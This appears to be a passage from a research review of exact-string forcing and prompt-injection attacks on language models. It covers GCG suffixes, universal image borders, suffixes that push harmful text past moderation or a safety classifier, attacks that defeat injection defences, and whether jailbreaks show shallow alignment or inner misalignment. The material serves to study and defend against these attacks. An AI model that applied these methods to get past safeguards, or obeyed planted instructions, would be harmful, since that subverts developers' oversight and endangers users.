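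Much of this success depended on copying. Each search started from a prompt that repeated the target as many times as would fit. For 28% of the strings, that prompt was enough because the model continued the repetition. The other searches mostly had to adjust a copying prompt that almost worked, which is much easier than finding a gibberish prompt from scratch. When the researchers started from random tokens instead, they forced only two of the first 20 strings.

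The repeated-target prompt is also an exact-string attack, and writing it requires no access to the model. Gibberish prompts failed to transfer, but this one would probably work on many other models, because continuing a repeated text is a common ability.

An open model can help guide an attack on another model even when prompts optimised on the open model alone don't transfer. With Vicuna-13B as the guide, the researchers' method forced 38.8% of strings from Vicuna-7B, compared with none for prompts optimised only on Vicuna-13B. With Vicuna-7B as its own guide, the rate was 79.1%. Some of the 38.8% may have come from repeated access to Vicuna-7B, since a version of the attack that used random swaps and no guide also worked on that model.

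Keeping the weights secret therefore gives some protection against exact-string forcing, but less if the developer lets users see token probabilities. Hayase and colleagues leave attacks that don't use these probabilities to future research.

### One attack for many inputs

A universal attack has to work on inputs the attacker hasn't seen. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found fixed patterns of small changes that fool an image classifier when added to many different pictures. According to Liu and colleagues, the altered pictures also fooled other classifiers, but the 2017 study looked only at untargeted attacks. Wallace and colleagues applied the same idea to language with their text triggers.

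The usual method is to minimise the average loss over a set of training inputs:

universal loss(x) = [loss₁(x) + loss₂(x) + … + loss_N(x)] / N

Each term is the loss of the same attack x on a different input. An attack that depends on the details of one input will do badly on the others, so the average favours attacks that exploit something the inputs have in common. Zou and colleagues also averaged over models to look for suffixes that were both universal and transferable.

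Universal attacks can be very effective when many outputs count as success. Hayase and colleagues optimised a 20-token suffix on 20 harmful strings to get them past OpenAI's moderation system, a classifier that flags harmful text. With the suffix attached, 99.2% of the other 554 strings got through. About a third of the full set got through without a suffix, but most of the improvement is due to the attack.

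A single suffix can also force exact outputs across different prompts. Geiping and colleagues found one that makes LLaMA-2 repeat unseen system prompts. The output differs each time, but the suffix only has to trigger copying. Another of their suffixes ends any conversation by forcing the same target every time, the single token that ends a reply.

Both are easier than making a model output a different, unrelated sentence for each kind of input. *Semantic Router* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that accept images, by optimising a border six pixels wide and placing it around many photographs. The same border might make a model write a particular poetic sentence when the photograph shows a truck and a fact about crayfish when it shows a mountain. The attack succeeds only if the model outputs the right target's tokens in the right order.

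The researchers describe the effect on the model's image encoder, the part that turns pictures into vectors, with the approximation

encoder(x + δ) ≈ encoder(δ) + J × x

where x is the photograph, δ is the border, and J is a matrix that describes how the encoder responds to small changes near δ. The first term is the same for every photograph and moves them all to an unusual region of the encoder's output. The second differs between photographs and pushes each kind towards its own target. When the researchers plotted the activations of a model called LLaVA, the photographs with the border did form a cluster far from the normal ones, with a separate group inside it for each kind of subject.

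The same reasoning suggests that a border may not be able to send two pictures to different targets if the pictures are too similar. Suppose the encoder can magnify differences between pictures at most tenfold. Two pictures that are 0.5 apart then end up at most 5 apart, so no border can send each to its own target if the targets require vectors that are 8 apart. Consecutive frames from a car's camera should therefore be harder to send to different targets than pictures of trucks and mountains. Li and colleagues treat this as a qualitative guide because the approximation has a sizeable error.

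On photographs that the researchers hadn't used in the search, the results were:

| Targets | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two, one word each | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93% |
| Five, one word each | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66% |
| Nine, one word each | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31% |
| Two, ten words each | Average of three models | 83% |
| Five, four words each | Average of three models | 54% |

So the number of targets seems to matter more than their length. Each additional target requires the same border to distinguish another kind of picture, whereas a longer sentence may need little extra control after its first few words. The size of the altered area also matters. Four small corner patches, with less than a quarter as many pixels as the border, failed completely on two of the three models once there were eight targets.

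In a test on driving videos, one border made the models give five different commands, such as "accelerate", depending on the scene. It succeeded on 62% of new frames on average. Some controllers for cars and robots choose each action from the current picture alone, so a single border could in principle steer a whole journey. However, Li and colleagues added the border digitally and didn't test it under real lighting or motion. They also had full access to the models, and didn't test the border against a model whose weights they didn't have.

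### Shared flaws and flaws of a single model

An attack's success across many prompts is weak evidence that different models have the same flaw. A suffix that stops a model from refusing new requests must affect something the model does with all of them, such as producing activity along the refusal direction. But the search for that suffix may have used only one model, and the same tokens may have no effect on another model's refusal direction. Li and colleagues' border shows how general an attack on one model can be, but there is no evidence that it works on a second.

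Transfer is more direct evidence of a shared flaw, but only when it succeeds. In 2016, targeted transfer of image attacks from a single network looked almost impossible, yet later attacks on some networks succeeded most of the time. The improvement came from better source networks and loss functions, not from the networks becoming more alike. Hayase and colleagues tested exact-string transfer with prompts optimised on one ordinary model, the condition under which targeted image attacks did worst.

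Their result therefore does not rule out many prompts that force the same string from both models. There are roughly 10^90 possible prompts of 20 tokens. Suppose one in 10^30 of them forces a certain string from model A, the same share forces it from model B, and the two sets are unrelated. Then about 10^30 prompts work on both. But a search that uses only model A will pick one of the 10^60 prompts that work on A, and the chance that this prompt also works on B is one in 10^30.

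Attackers have forced exact strings from several model families when they could search on the model itself, which suggests that the weakness isn't peculiar to one training run. Forcing prompts may therefore exist for language models in general, even if each prompt found works on only one model. The refusal-breaking results suggest that models are more closely alike, because a prompt found on one model often works on another without further search, and more often when the two models represent ordinary text similarly.

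Two experiments could separate these explanations. The first would optimise exact-string prompts on several models at once and test them on another, as Liu and colleagues did with images, but would exclude prompts that contain the target string. The second would train a new language model on gibberish prompts and the strings they force, adapting the mislabelled training set of Ilyas and colleagues. If the new model became better at predicting normal text, the gibberish would have to contain patterns from real language; otherwise, the prompts would more likely exploit quirks of the model used to find them.

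## Whether training for robustness reduces outside control

A developer who learns of an attack can train the model to withstand it. Researchers have tried this on image classifiers since 2014. The training helps, but many defended networks have later failed against attacks that their developers hadn't tested.

### Adversarial training of image classifiers

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training a precise goal. The developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

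average over the training images of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, L is the network's loss, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as shifting each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The attacker maximises the loss inside the brackets by finding the most damaging change to each image, and the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low despite these changes.

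Suppose network A has a loss of 0.1 on unaltered pictures and 2.3 on the worst allowed versions of them, while network B has losses of 0.3 and 0.7. Ordinary training favours A, whereas adversarial training favours B even though B does worse on unaltered pictures.

If the worst-case loss is small for an image, no allowed change to that image can fool the network. But nobody can compute the worst case exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack takes many small steps that each increase the loss, and moves the image back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. To check the approximation, they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were similar, so gradient-based attacks probably can't find anything much worse, though a rare, more damaging change could still exist.

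Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best network correctly labelled 46% of small colour photographs in ten classes and 89% of handwritten digits. *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018) reports that these rates fell only to 44.71% and 88.79% after other researchers tried their own attacks. These early results are not the current record, but they held up unusually well.

Many other defences did not hold up. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) notes that an earlier form of adversarial training, which used an attack that takes a single large step, was insufficient against PGD. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concludes more generally that a model's robustness is limited by the strength of the attack used to train it.

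A defence can also appear to work because it makes gradients unreliable for finding adversarial images, even though those images still exist. *Claudini* cites a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, among the evidence that fixed tests overstate how well defences work. Breaking a defence usually requires an attack designed for it, and AI agents can now design some of these attacks. On a 2025 benchmark of 75 image defences, the best agents broke 21% of the real-world ones.

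Training for robustness also has drawbacks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that computation grows with the number of PGD steps. With ten steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times as long. The review also reports that the resulting networks are mainly robust to the kinds of attack used in training.

Training for robustness also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. This may be because the network learns to ignore the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied, which help it classify those pictures.

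Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, found a related trade-off among 18 well-known ImageNet classifiers. The more accurate a network was, the smaller the change an attacker needed to fool it. Those networks had only ordinary training, so the study doesn't measure how much adversarial training reduces accuracy.

### Whether forcing prompts become readable

Attacks on robust image classifiers tend to change pictures visibly. If a network ignores faint patterns, an attacker who wants it to label a dog as a cat has to add something that looks like part of a cat. The network's gradients therefore point towards changes a person would recognise, and researchers call them perceptually aligned gradients.

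This suggests a test for language models. If training made a model robust in the same sense as those image classifiers, the prompts that still forced a string should resemble requests for it, or at least concern the same subject. By contrast, the prompt that made LLaMA-2 output a 19-digit number was a jumble of word fragments from which no reader could have predicted the reply.

The comparison is imperfect because an attacker can usually replace the whole prompt, whereas image attacks have to stay close to a real picture. GCG's search also doesn't favor readable text, and gibberish prompts vastly outnumber readable ones, so it will keep finding gibberish until almost none works.

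Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025), in *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, tried to give a language model more meaningful gradients. During training, they computed the gradient of the loss at each input token and required the model to identify the token from it. The total loss was

loss = next-token loss + 2 × loss for recovering the input tokens

If the gradients contain information about the real prompt, an attacker who follows them should be led back towards sensible text. The researchers trained small models with three layers and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens on simple children's stories. They then used GCG to search for prompts that would produce the continuations of sentences from the test set. The table compares ordinary training with the variant that was best at reconstructing prompts:

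| | Ordinary training | Inverse language modelling |
|---|---|---|
| GCG success rate | 95.9% | 82.8% |
| Perplexity of the original text | 44 | 45 |
| Perplexity of successful attack prompts | 17,344 | 10,929 |
| Similarity in meaning to the original text (1 = identical) | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here a separate one, predicts a text. A perplexity of 44 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 44 equally likely tokens. The attack prompts became somewhat more predictable after the new training, but they were still gibberish and had almost nothing to do with the original text.

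This is only a weak test of the idea, because the training left the model easy to attack. Gabrielli and colleagues also describe success in terms of how many tokens match between the replies to the original text and to the attack, so the success rates are not exact-match rates. Even after successful attacks, the target's average loss was about 11. If that is summed over the target's tokens, it corresponds to a probability of around 1 in 60,000, and if it is averaged per token, the probability is far lower.

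One variant of the training reduced GCG's success rate to 0.8%. The researchers got the same result when they retrained the model from scratch, but they have no explanation for it. The training may have spoiled the gradients at the input tokens, as some failed image defences did. Researchers could test this by running a search based on random swaps, which needs no gradients, or by trying the prompts that worked on the other variants.

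### Defences tested by forcing a fixed output

Several recent defences for language models address prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a document or web page that the model reads on a user's behalf. Current products are vulnerable even to attacks that don't use optimised gibberish. *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) quotes independent tests from PIArena, a 2026 benchmark, in which GPT-4o followed planted instructions 92% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 83%, GPT-5 70% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 31%. Newer models have since replaced all four and may have different rates.

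Researchers often test these defences with a simple form of exact-string forcing. They plant text meant to make the model output a fixed word, and they count the attack as successful if that word appears at the start of the reply. This is easy to check without a judge model.

Meta-SecAlign is a version of Llama trained to treat text in a separate "untrusted" part of its input as material to work on, never as instructions. The algorithms that AI agents wrote in *Claudini* forced the 70-billion-parameter version to reply "Hacked" on every test instruction, while the best earlier method succeeded on 82%. The agents had developed the algorithms on three unrelated models, with random strings as targets, and had never optimised them for prompt injection.

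Both tests used the same defence. Someone who used only the earlier attacks would have concluded that it protected nearly one instruction in five, but a better search could defeat it on all of them.

GPT-5.5's algorithm that copied the target into the starting suffix had the lowest loss on random strings, but it did worse on Meta-SecAlign than the best tuned earlier method. GPT-5.5's best algorithm without this shortcut succeeded on Meta-SecAlign 92% of the time. Low loss on random strings therefore predicted success against a trained defence only when a better search produced it.

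The same project attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that judges whether a message breaks a safety policy. The target was a fixed reply that rates the message as safe without any reasoning first. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, suffixes from the best agent-written algorithm succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. The agents had developed their algorithms on a single harmful request, and the loss on that request was a poor guide to which algorithm would work best on others. The best earlier method had a lower loss than the agent-written one on that request (0.02 compared with 0.13) but a higher loss on the new ones (0.91 compared with 0.23).

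### Training against a continuous attacker

Penman added a defence to Qwen3.5-9B without changing the model's own weights. The software around the model marks text from untrusted sources, and small trained networks called adapters then edit the model's internal vectors at the marked positions. The edit is meant to tell the model not to follow instructions found there. An attacker can write anything in the marked text but can't remove the mark, because the mark isn't text.

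Penman tested the defence by running GCG on 50 instructions, with full access to the weights and a 20-token suffix. Without the defence, GCG succeeded on all 50, almost always at its first step. With the defence, it succeeded on 36 (72%) and typically needed 69 steps.

Penman then used adversarial training to strengthen the adapters. GCG was too slow to run inside the training loop, since each attack takes minutes. Training on stored GCG attacks didn't work well either, because the adapters learned to block those attacks but not new ones. GCG's success rate fell only as low as 28% and then rose again.

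The solution was to let the training attacker adjust the input vectors directly, as image attackers adjust pixels. Each training step has two parts:

1. The attacker searches for vectors, within a fixed distance of the real ones, that make the model carry out the planted instruction.
2. The adapters learn to produce the correct answer despite those vectors.

This training applies the min-max scheme of Mądry and colleagues to text. The distance limit is twice the average length of a token's vector, while neighbouring tokens are about 1.15 average lengths apart. According to Penman, the limit includes every possible token replacement, and so any text the attacker could write at those positions.

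After 300 training steps, GCG succeeded on 7 of the 50 instructions, or 14%. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 26%. A second run of the training, starting from an earlier version of the adapters, also ended at 14%.

GCG still succeeded on seven instructions, so either the training attacker sometimes missed the worst vectors, or the adapters did not always handle them on new passages, or both. The remaining weak points also shifted during training. After another 100 steps, GCG succeeded on nine instructions, only two of which were among the original seven.

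By Penman's strict reading, the attacker got the model to follow an instruction in only one or two of the seven successes. In two of the seven, the model printed the forced word and then did the user's task as usual. In three others, the user's text was only a word or a line long, and the model printed the forced word with some noise and no answer. The forced-word test therefore overstated the attacker's control in this case.

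The adapters did much worse against injections written by a language model trained by reinforcement learning. With ten attempts per item, a judge counted 83.6% of 1,024 items as broken, while Penman read the replies and put the figure at 31.4%. Most of these attacks planted false information instead of instructions, and the adapters had not been trained to make the model resist false information. The image reviews describe the same pattern, in which robustness extends mainly to the kinds of attack used in training.

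The adversarial training barely affected ordinary usefulness. On a benchmark of 9,160 items, the share of legitimate questions the model answered fell from 93.7% to 93.1%. But the training made the model much worse at copying marked text that has no structure. The model copied 92.7% of strings of random tokens exactly before the training and 28% afterwards. It still copied normal passages and random keys almost perfectly.

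The loss of copying ability matters for exact-string forcing because copying is the easiest way to make a model output a random string. The training may have made this method less reliable by weakening the model's ability to copy, but honest users sometimes need that ability. Penman expects that including copying tasks among the attacked examples would preserve it, but hasn't tested this.

### Why a failed forcing attack can mislead

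*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) shows how a forcing attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. The defence, also called CounterSteer, protects AI agents that use tools such as email. It subtracts a fixed vector from the model's internal state at every token of text that a tool returns. The vector comes from comparing cases where the model followed a planted instruction with cases where it resisted.

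The defence works well against attempts to make an agent use a tool the attacker chose. GCG succeeded in 2 of 52 cases when Russinovich gave it the exact vector and full access to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Parameter manipulation is a harder problem. In this attack, the agent uses the right tool but with a detail the attacker supplied, such as a different recipient for an email.

GCG seemed to fail here too. It targeted a tool call containing the attacker's detail and succeeded in 1 of 52 cases, and in that case the planted instruction already worked without an optimised suffix. Russinovich declined to call this robustness because GCG had targeted a call at the very start of the reply. The model normally reasons before it acts, and the call came after the reasoning in all 306 successful manipulations Russinovich had observed.

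A formula shows what the attack left out. If r stands for the reasoning the model writes first, the probability of the attacker's call is

p(call | prompt) = sum over all r of p(r | prompt) × p(call | prompt, r)

The forcing attack tries to raise only the term in which the reasoning r is empty. Suppose the model skips its reasoning once in 100,000 replies and makes the attacker's call in 30% of all replies. The empty term then contributes at most 0.001 percentage points to that 30%. If the optimiser can't raise this term, the attack will count as a failure even though the model often makes the call.

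Russinovich then tried to force the call after a sample of the model's own reasoning. In 51 of 52 cases, the search stalled, usually with the loss still high. A few attacks reached a low loss, but only for the sampled reasoning, which the model no longer wrote once the search had changed the suffix.

The attack itself also seemed weak. On the undefended model, planted instructions worked in 38 of 52 cases without an optimised suffix and in only 28 with one, so results from this attack can't establish that a defence is strong.

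A much simpler attack got past the CounterSteer defence. Russinovich tried 24 ordinary wordings of the planted instruction on each of 18 cases, and at least one wording worked in 13 of them. CounterSteer still reduced the success rate of individual attempts from 71% to 30%. When a version of the same model was retrained with SecAlign, the method behind Meta-SecAlign, the attack worked in only 1 of the 18 cases, but the training had included the same kinds of wording.

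When a model reasons before answering, a low success rate on an exact-string test may mean that the string is hard to force, or only that it is hard to force as the first thing the model writes. Attackers can sometimes force GPT-OSS-Safeguard to reply without reasoning, so forcing a string at the first position isn't always impossible. But a developer can't treat a failed attack at that position as proof of safety.

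### Separating the developer's control from the outsider's

An ordinary language model receives its developer's instructions and an attacker's text through the same channel. A model with a separate channel for each could in principle be hard for an outsider to force while remaining easy for its developer to steer.

One of Penman's control experiments gives some evidence for this. With the original defence switched on, GCG succeeded in 72% of cases when its suffix was in the marked, untrusted text, and in all 50 cases when it was in the unmarked, trusted instruction. The model was as easy to force from the trusted instruction as before, so the defence had changed only how much influence the untrusted text had.

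In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a separate control channel into their model, Mancelle-3B, from the start of its training. One component receives a list of features, chosen from 844 options, that the next stretch of text should or shouldn't have. The part that writes the text can read this list but can't change it. During training, the lists described the text that actually came next, so the model learned to rely on them.

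The researchers explain the benefit with a simplified case in which f is the type of source a text comes from, such as Wikipedia or Reddit. An ordinary model has to infer f from the text so far:

p(next token | text) = sum over f of p(next token | text, f) × p(f | text)

Whoever writes the text therefore influences the model's estimate of f. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can make the model continue as if the text came from Reddit. This resembles the mixture theorem of Wolf and colleagues, where each sentence of a prompt shifts the odds between a good and a bad component. If the developer supplies f directly, the model uses p(next token | text, f), and the text can no longer change the estimate of f, though it can still affect the next token in other ways.

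In the main test, the developer steered each model to express a particular concept in its replies, and an attacker added text to the user's request to remove it. The attacker saw only the replies and had up to eight attempts per concept to improve the text. A judge scored how strongly the replies still expressed the concept:

| Model | Method of steering | Share of the effect left after the attack |
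|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B | Control channel, set from example texts | 92% |
| Mancelle-3B | Control channel, set from a one-sentence description | 88% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Instruction in the prompt, with extra training to follow it | 85% |
| Pythia-2.8B | List of features in the prompt, with extra training to follow it | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Instruction in the prompt | 26% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Instruction in the prompt | 19% |

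The Pythia results show that the control channel doesn't account for the whole difference. Extra training to follow instructions in the prompt protected almost as well against this attack, though the attack was not very strong.

The two approaches differed more clearly under stronger attacks. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning removed at most 2 of 37 concepts from Mancelle-3B, but 21 of 47 from Pythia with the trained instruction. When the attacker could optimise input vectors directly, Mancelle-3B kept 81% of the effect and the two Pythia versions kept 33% to 42%.

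Castillo and colleagues also trained a 400-million-parameter version and compared it with a conventional model of similar size, trained on the same data with the same recipe. After each attack on the input, the version with the control channel scored 1.25 to 1.50 out of 2 for expressing the concepts, while the conventional model scored at most 0.83. This comparison is better evidence for the design than the one between Mancelle-3B and Qwen, because those two models differ in many other ways.

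Developers and outsiders can therefore have different degrees of control over a model. Bhargava and colleagues define controllability so that an output counts as reachable regardless of who supplies the input. If a model has one input channel for the developer and another for outsiders, each channel has its own set of reachable outputs, and a developer would want the developer's set to be large and the outsiders' set to be small.

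The experiments don't establish how small the second set is for exact strings. The attackers tried to remove a concept, which is an untargeted goal because any reply without the concept counts as a success. A model could keep expressing the concept and still be vulnerable to an attack that forces one chosen sentence.

The separation is also incomplete. An attacker who could write directly into the network's internal vectors removed most of the steering. When the developer leaves the control channel unset, Mancelle-3B fills it in with its own predictions based on the text so far. An attacker might manipulate those predictions through the prompt, though Castillo and colleagues expect this to require access to the weights.

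## Whether forced strings show that alignment is shallow

The argument from forced strings to shallow alignment has two premises:

1. With the right prompt, an attacker can make a language model output almost any string.
2. No prompt could make a deeply aligned model output a string that its developer trained it not to produce.

If both are true, today's models are not deeply aligned. Forcing a single forbidden string would be enough to support this conclusion, even if most strings could not be forced. The argument does need a clear definition of "deeply aligned", because people use "shallow" in at least four ways. It can mean that alignment affects only the first few tokens of a reply, works through only a few internal directions, is easy to undo, or doesn't reflect the model's aims.

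The claim that attackers can force almost any string goes beyond the evidence. Short prompts can force only a tiny share of much longer strings, and searches for a working prompt often fail even when the target is a single token chosen at random. But attackers have forced some forbidden strings from models trained to avoid them. In one test, ADC+ made Llama-2-7B-Chat produce about three quarters of the harmful strings, and Geiping and colleagues made the same model swear. The argument that alignment is shallow therefore depends on whether deep alignment would have prevented those outputs.

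### The case for the inference

Geiping and colleagues ask whether anyone can confine a language model, or whether a user who can type anything can get any behaviour the model is capable of. They conclude that, for now, developers have to treat every output generated from user input as insecure, and that there may be no fix. They doubt that more instructions and better preference data would help, because researchers have studied adversarial images since 2013 without solving the problem. On their project page, Zou and colleagues say it is unclear whether developers can ever fully prevent such attacks, and suggest that the nature of deep learning may make the attacks inevitable.

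Both groups make a claim about security, meaning what an outsider can get a model to output. Neither says that alignment is shallow, which would be a claim about what training did to the model. The suggestion that these attacks are inevitable counts against inferring shallow alignment from forced strings. If every neural network has the weakness, attackers could force forbidden strings from a model however well its developer had aligned it. Someone could consistently reply that all alignment produced by training is then shallow, but in that case we can't use forced strings to tell a well-aligned network from a badly aligned one.

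Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that alignment is shallow. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and an attacker can set these norms against each other. In one example, someone claims to be a philosophy professor who wants to make an ethics class more vivid, and asks for a realistic account of how a person could cause mass harm. The model then follows whichever tendency the wording activates more strongly. People fall for similar tricks, but they can stop and weigh the conflicting norms, especially when the stakes are high and nobody is rushing them.

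Millière argues that current training doesn't give models this ability. It teaches them how to respond to particular kinds of prompt, so developers have to keep patching models against new attacks. Millière's earlier paper, *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023), describes such attacks as a symptom of deeper problems with alignment, not a temporary obstacle.

The argument that alignment is shallow relies on refusal-breaking attacks in ordinary language and makes almost no use of forced strings. Millière considers attacks made of meaningless tokens easier to deal with, because a separate classifier can detect them. That is plausible for typical GCG suffixes, which look nothing like normal text, but the classifier wouldn't catch a copying prompt written in plain English.

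### Tool calls as strings

An AI agent acts by writing text. To send an email, for example, it might write

send_email(to="Dana", body="The invoice is attached.")

The software around the model reads this line and sends the message. If the software runs every call the model writes, whoever controls the string also controls the action.

Geiping and colleagues tested this with a made-up email function. They optimised a suffix to make LLaMA2-7b-chat repeat its hidden system prompt and email it to the attacker. The success rate, measured as average overlap with the target, was 54.7%, compared with 90.4% for a suffix that only makes the model repeat the system prompt. This doesn't measure how many emails would have arrived, because a call with one wrong character in the address has a high overlap but sends the attacker nothing.

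For tool calls, an attacker does need exact strings, or at least exact parts of them, because software may reject a call with a misspelt function name. Recovery also helps less, because an apology in the model's next sentence doesn't bring back an email the software has already sent.

The developer can limit the damage by having the software check tool calls before running them, for instance by allowing only known recipients. Forcing a tool call can also be harder than forcing a reply in a chat window, as Russinovich found with a model that reasons before it acts.

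These risks don't depend on how deep a model's alignment is. If an attacker forces an agent to transfer money, the account holder loses the money whatever the model's goals are.

### Copying, quoting and harmless strings

A language model that repeats text on request can output almost any string, so its ability to output a forbidden one doesn't show what it would write in other circumstances. For a related reason, Jiang and Haghtalab urge caution about judging a model's safety from its outputs alone, especially when the inputs are unlike normal use. Their surjectivity theorem shows that some input can in principle produce any given output.

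Repeating a sentence is also different from endorsing it. If someone asks an assistant to translate a threatening letter for the police, the correct reply contains the threat. A deeply aligned model should therefore output forbidden strings in some contexts. The premise about deep alignment should be narrowed to say that no prompt could make the model output a forbidden string inappropriately. An exact-match test can't check this by itself, because it only compares strings.

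However, some forced strings are not copied from the prompt. A prompt of Chinese characters made LLaMA-2 write a web address that the prompt couldn't have contained. A model also has no legitimate reason to swear at a user or promise a refund in response to gibberish, so those outputs were inappropriate even under the narrower premise. These outputs show that training failed to produce the behaviour the developer wanted on those inputs, but not why.

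Attackers can also force harmless strings, and even behaviour that alignment training encourages, which is a reason to doubt that forcing works because a model's values are weak. Geiping and colleagues optimised prompts that make LLaMA2-7b-chat refuse, whatever text comes before them. Some of these prompts mention bombs or murder, so the model may be declining what looks like a dangerous request, but the longer ones are harder to interpret. If forced swearing shows that a model's politeness is shallow, then forced refusals show the same about its helpfulness, and forced digits about its habit of answering in sentences, so nearly everything a model learns would count as shallow.

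A defender of the inference can accept that, because a weakness is still a problem when other networks share it. But the weakness would then come from how networks respond to optimised inputs, and better alignment training might not remove it.

Image classifiers have the same weakness, even though they have no values for training to get wrong. The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that they may still be reliable enough despite misclassifying adversarial images that wouldn't mislead a person. Whether a system is reliable enough depends on how often people attack it, which is rare for a program that sorts holiday photographs but likely for a public chatbot.

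How far a forced string should change someone's mind depends on how surprising it would be if alignment were deep. In terms of odds,

odds of shallow alignment after = odds before × p(forced | shallow) / p(forced | deep)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers can force a certain string from 99% of shallowly aligned models and 90% of deeply aligned ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so someone who thought a model had a 50% chance of being shallowly aligned should raise that to only 52% after seeing attackers force the string from it. If attackers could force the string from 20% of deeply aligned models, the ratio would be 4.95, and the same person should raise the estimate to 83%.

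The premise that no prompt could force a deeply aligned model to output a chosen string means that the second probability is zero. Researchers can't measure this probability directly, because they have no agreed example of a deeply aligned model to attack. The results on harmless strings and image classifiers suggest it is well above zero.

### Whose control counts

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject a similar inference, that jailbreaks (refusal-breaking attacks) show that AI is hard to control. They reject it because "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method".

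The researcher Sam Marks quotes this line and disagrees with it in a comment on *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023). Marks argues that the developer wanted a model that would never say racist things whatever the input, but an attacker can easily find an input that makes it do so, which means the developer has failed at alignment and the attacker has succeeded. Marks suggests this happens partly because the model still tends to continue text plausibly, as it learned to do in the first stage of training, and that removing such tendencies is part of alignment. Another commenter defends Belrose and Pope, arguing that a human is still in control because a human has to carry out the jailbreak.

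The two sides disagree mainly about whose control counts. Exact-string forcing supports Belrose and Pope in one respect, since someone who can choose a model's output word for word has a lot of control over the model. It also supports Marks, because the developer didn't want that person to have that control.

Marks's standard of good behaviour whatever the input is close to the premise about deep alignment. People don't meet that standard either, since con artists and interrogators can get many of them to act against their principles. But people don't face an attacker who can restart the conversation 256,000 times, which is how many suffixes GCG tests in a full run.

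### Four meanings of "shallow"

The table shows how each kind of attack bears on the four meanings:

| Alignment is shallow if it… | Most direct evidence | What refusal-breaking adds | What exact-string forcing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| affects only the first few tokens of a reply | Token probabilities before and after alignment training | Strong evidence when a forced opening leads to a complete harmful answer | Little so far, though the loss at later tokens could be informative |
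| works through only a few internal directions | Experiments that remove those directions | Suffixes designed to weaken a refusal direction often work | Unclear without measurements of the directions during forcing |
| is cheap to undo | The cost of retraining or editing the model | The cost of overriding many refusals with one prompt | The cost of overriding training for one particular string |
| doesn't reflect what the model aims at | Behaviour across many situations, with and without an attacker | Some evidence, because the model supplies the harmful content | Very little, because the attacker chooses the content |

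Refusal-breaking attacks give better evidence than exact-string forcing about whether alignment is concentrated in the first few tokens, because the attacker forces only the opening and the model writes the rest. If the model continues a forced "Sure, here is" with a complete harmful answer, little resistance remained after the opening. In exact-string forcing, the attacker optimises for every token of the target, so a success doesn't show whether the later tokens were hard to force.

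Someone who has a model's weights can often remove its alignment permanently. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that a method called Heretic strips the safeguards from open models with very little effort. The head of an AI security company told the newspaper that this was very complicated a year earlier, but people can now do it from a phone. Millière also cites research in which retraining a model on harmless examples brought back harmful behaviour.

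Forcing a string leaves the weights unchanged, and the model refuses as before once the suffix is removed, so the attack doesn't undo anything in this sense. It shows only how much it costs to override the training once, which was less than 20 cents for most of the harmful strings that Hayase and colleagues forced from an OpenAI model.

The pruning experiments by Orgad and colleagues suggest that alignment may have changed a model a great deal even if it is easy to undo.

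Alignment can also be shallow in one sense and deep in another. A model could refuse at any point in a reply but lose that ability after brief retraining. Another could have aims its developer would approve of but express them through a single internal direction. Resistance to attack does not prove that a model has good aims, because a model that no outsider could force might still consistently work towards something its developer never intended.

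### Deceived models and misaligned ones

The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues that refusals don't reflect what models aim at. It suggests that training may teach a model narrow rules that happen to produce refusals on the training examples but fail when a request looks different. The post calls this inner misalignment, meaning that a model behaves well in training but pursues a different objective from the intended one.

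The post covers only clear cases, such as requests for a nerve agent recipe. Models can identify these requests as harmful, trainers never reward compliance with them, and companies have strong reasons to prevent it. Yet attackers have gotten models to comply by translating the request into Zulu, putting it in the past tense or placing it inside a data file. A person who understood the rule against helping people cause harm would apply it in any language.

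Some commenters reply that a model can be deceived without being misaligned. In one well-known attack, the user claims that their late grandmother used to sing them to sleep with a recipe for napalm. If the story were true, the user would already know the recipe, and repeating it would do little further harm. On this view, the model's moral judgement is reasonable and its mistake is to accept the story. One commenter adds that such attacks work only on a model with some moral system, because otherwise a moral excuse would have no effect.

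Another commenter objects that gibberish attacks can't work this way, since they don't contain a false story for the model to believe. The same is true of most prompts that force exact strings. But these attacks could still work on a model without bad aims. Willison (2026) quotes researchers who attribute prompt injection to "role confusion", in which a model misjudges whether text comes from the user, the developer or an outside source. A change that people hardly notice can completely alter this judgement. A model could then follow an attacker's instructions because it mistakes them for the user's, which its developer usually intends it to follow.

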